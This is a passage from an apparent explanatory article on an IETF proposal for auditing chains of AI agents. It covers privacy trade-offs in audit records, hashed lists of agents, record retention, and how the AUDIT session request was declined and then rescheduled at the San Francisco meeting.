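| Alice's activity at different services | Use a different identifier for each service, or encrypt the shared one for a chosen auditor | Services can't match their records by themselves |
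| The names of earlier agents | Replace them with a meaningless identifier when the request leaves the company | Only the company that sent the request can look up the names |
| The fact that something happened at 09:30 | None | None |

Hiding the names of earlier agents is the most awkward of these trade-offs. If the orchestrator at agents.example caused the loss, the company under suspicion would hold the only list that identifies the orchestrator. When it sends the request, the company could register a digest of the list, with random data added so that nobody can guess the names from the digest. The company then couldn't change the list without being detected, but it could still refuse to hand the list over.

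Keeping Alice's text out of the log also lets the company delete the text later, since nothing can be removed from an append-only log. But if the company deletes the text after a month and Alice complains after two, the investigator has only its digest. The draft leaves rules on how long to keep records to a future guide.

### From a declined request to a session in San Francisco

In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting to find out whether enough people want to work on a subject. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), aimed to form a working group and put expected attendance at about 100. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft also backed it.

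Thomas Fossati objected on May 20 that the work seemed to overlap considerably with that of existing groups, including OAuth and WIMSE (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz had acknowledged in their message to the OAuth group that auditing would probably depend on that group's work. Under their plan, the main new element would be a common format for the records, and RATS, SCITT, web requests and possibly OAuth would also need additions.

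Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on chains in which some hops use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. Alice's payment could easily include such a hop, because her agent might use the bank's website while logged in as her. The bank would then receive her login cookie but no token naming the agent. The agent could add audit headers, but the bank would have no signature to check them against.

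The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on July 6, and the request's history gives no reason. The session took place instead at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which ran from November 14 to 20. The agenda allotted 90 minutes and barred presentations of specific solutions. Kühlewind had ten minutes to present the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Three speakers then had five minutes each for examples: Jonathan Rosenberg on ordinary users, Warren Kumari on companies setting up cloud services, and Nick Steele on auditing audio and text.

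The longest item was half an hour of open discussion about the proposed group's scope and charter, followed by ten minutes for questions to the room. Such a session can show support for a working group, but creating one takes a separate decision by the IETF's leadership.
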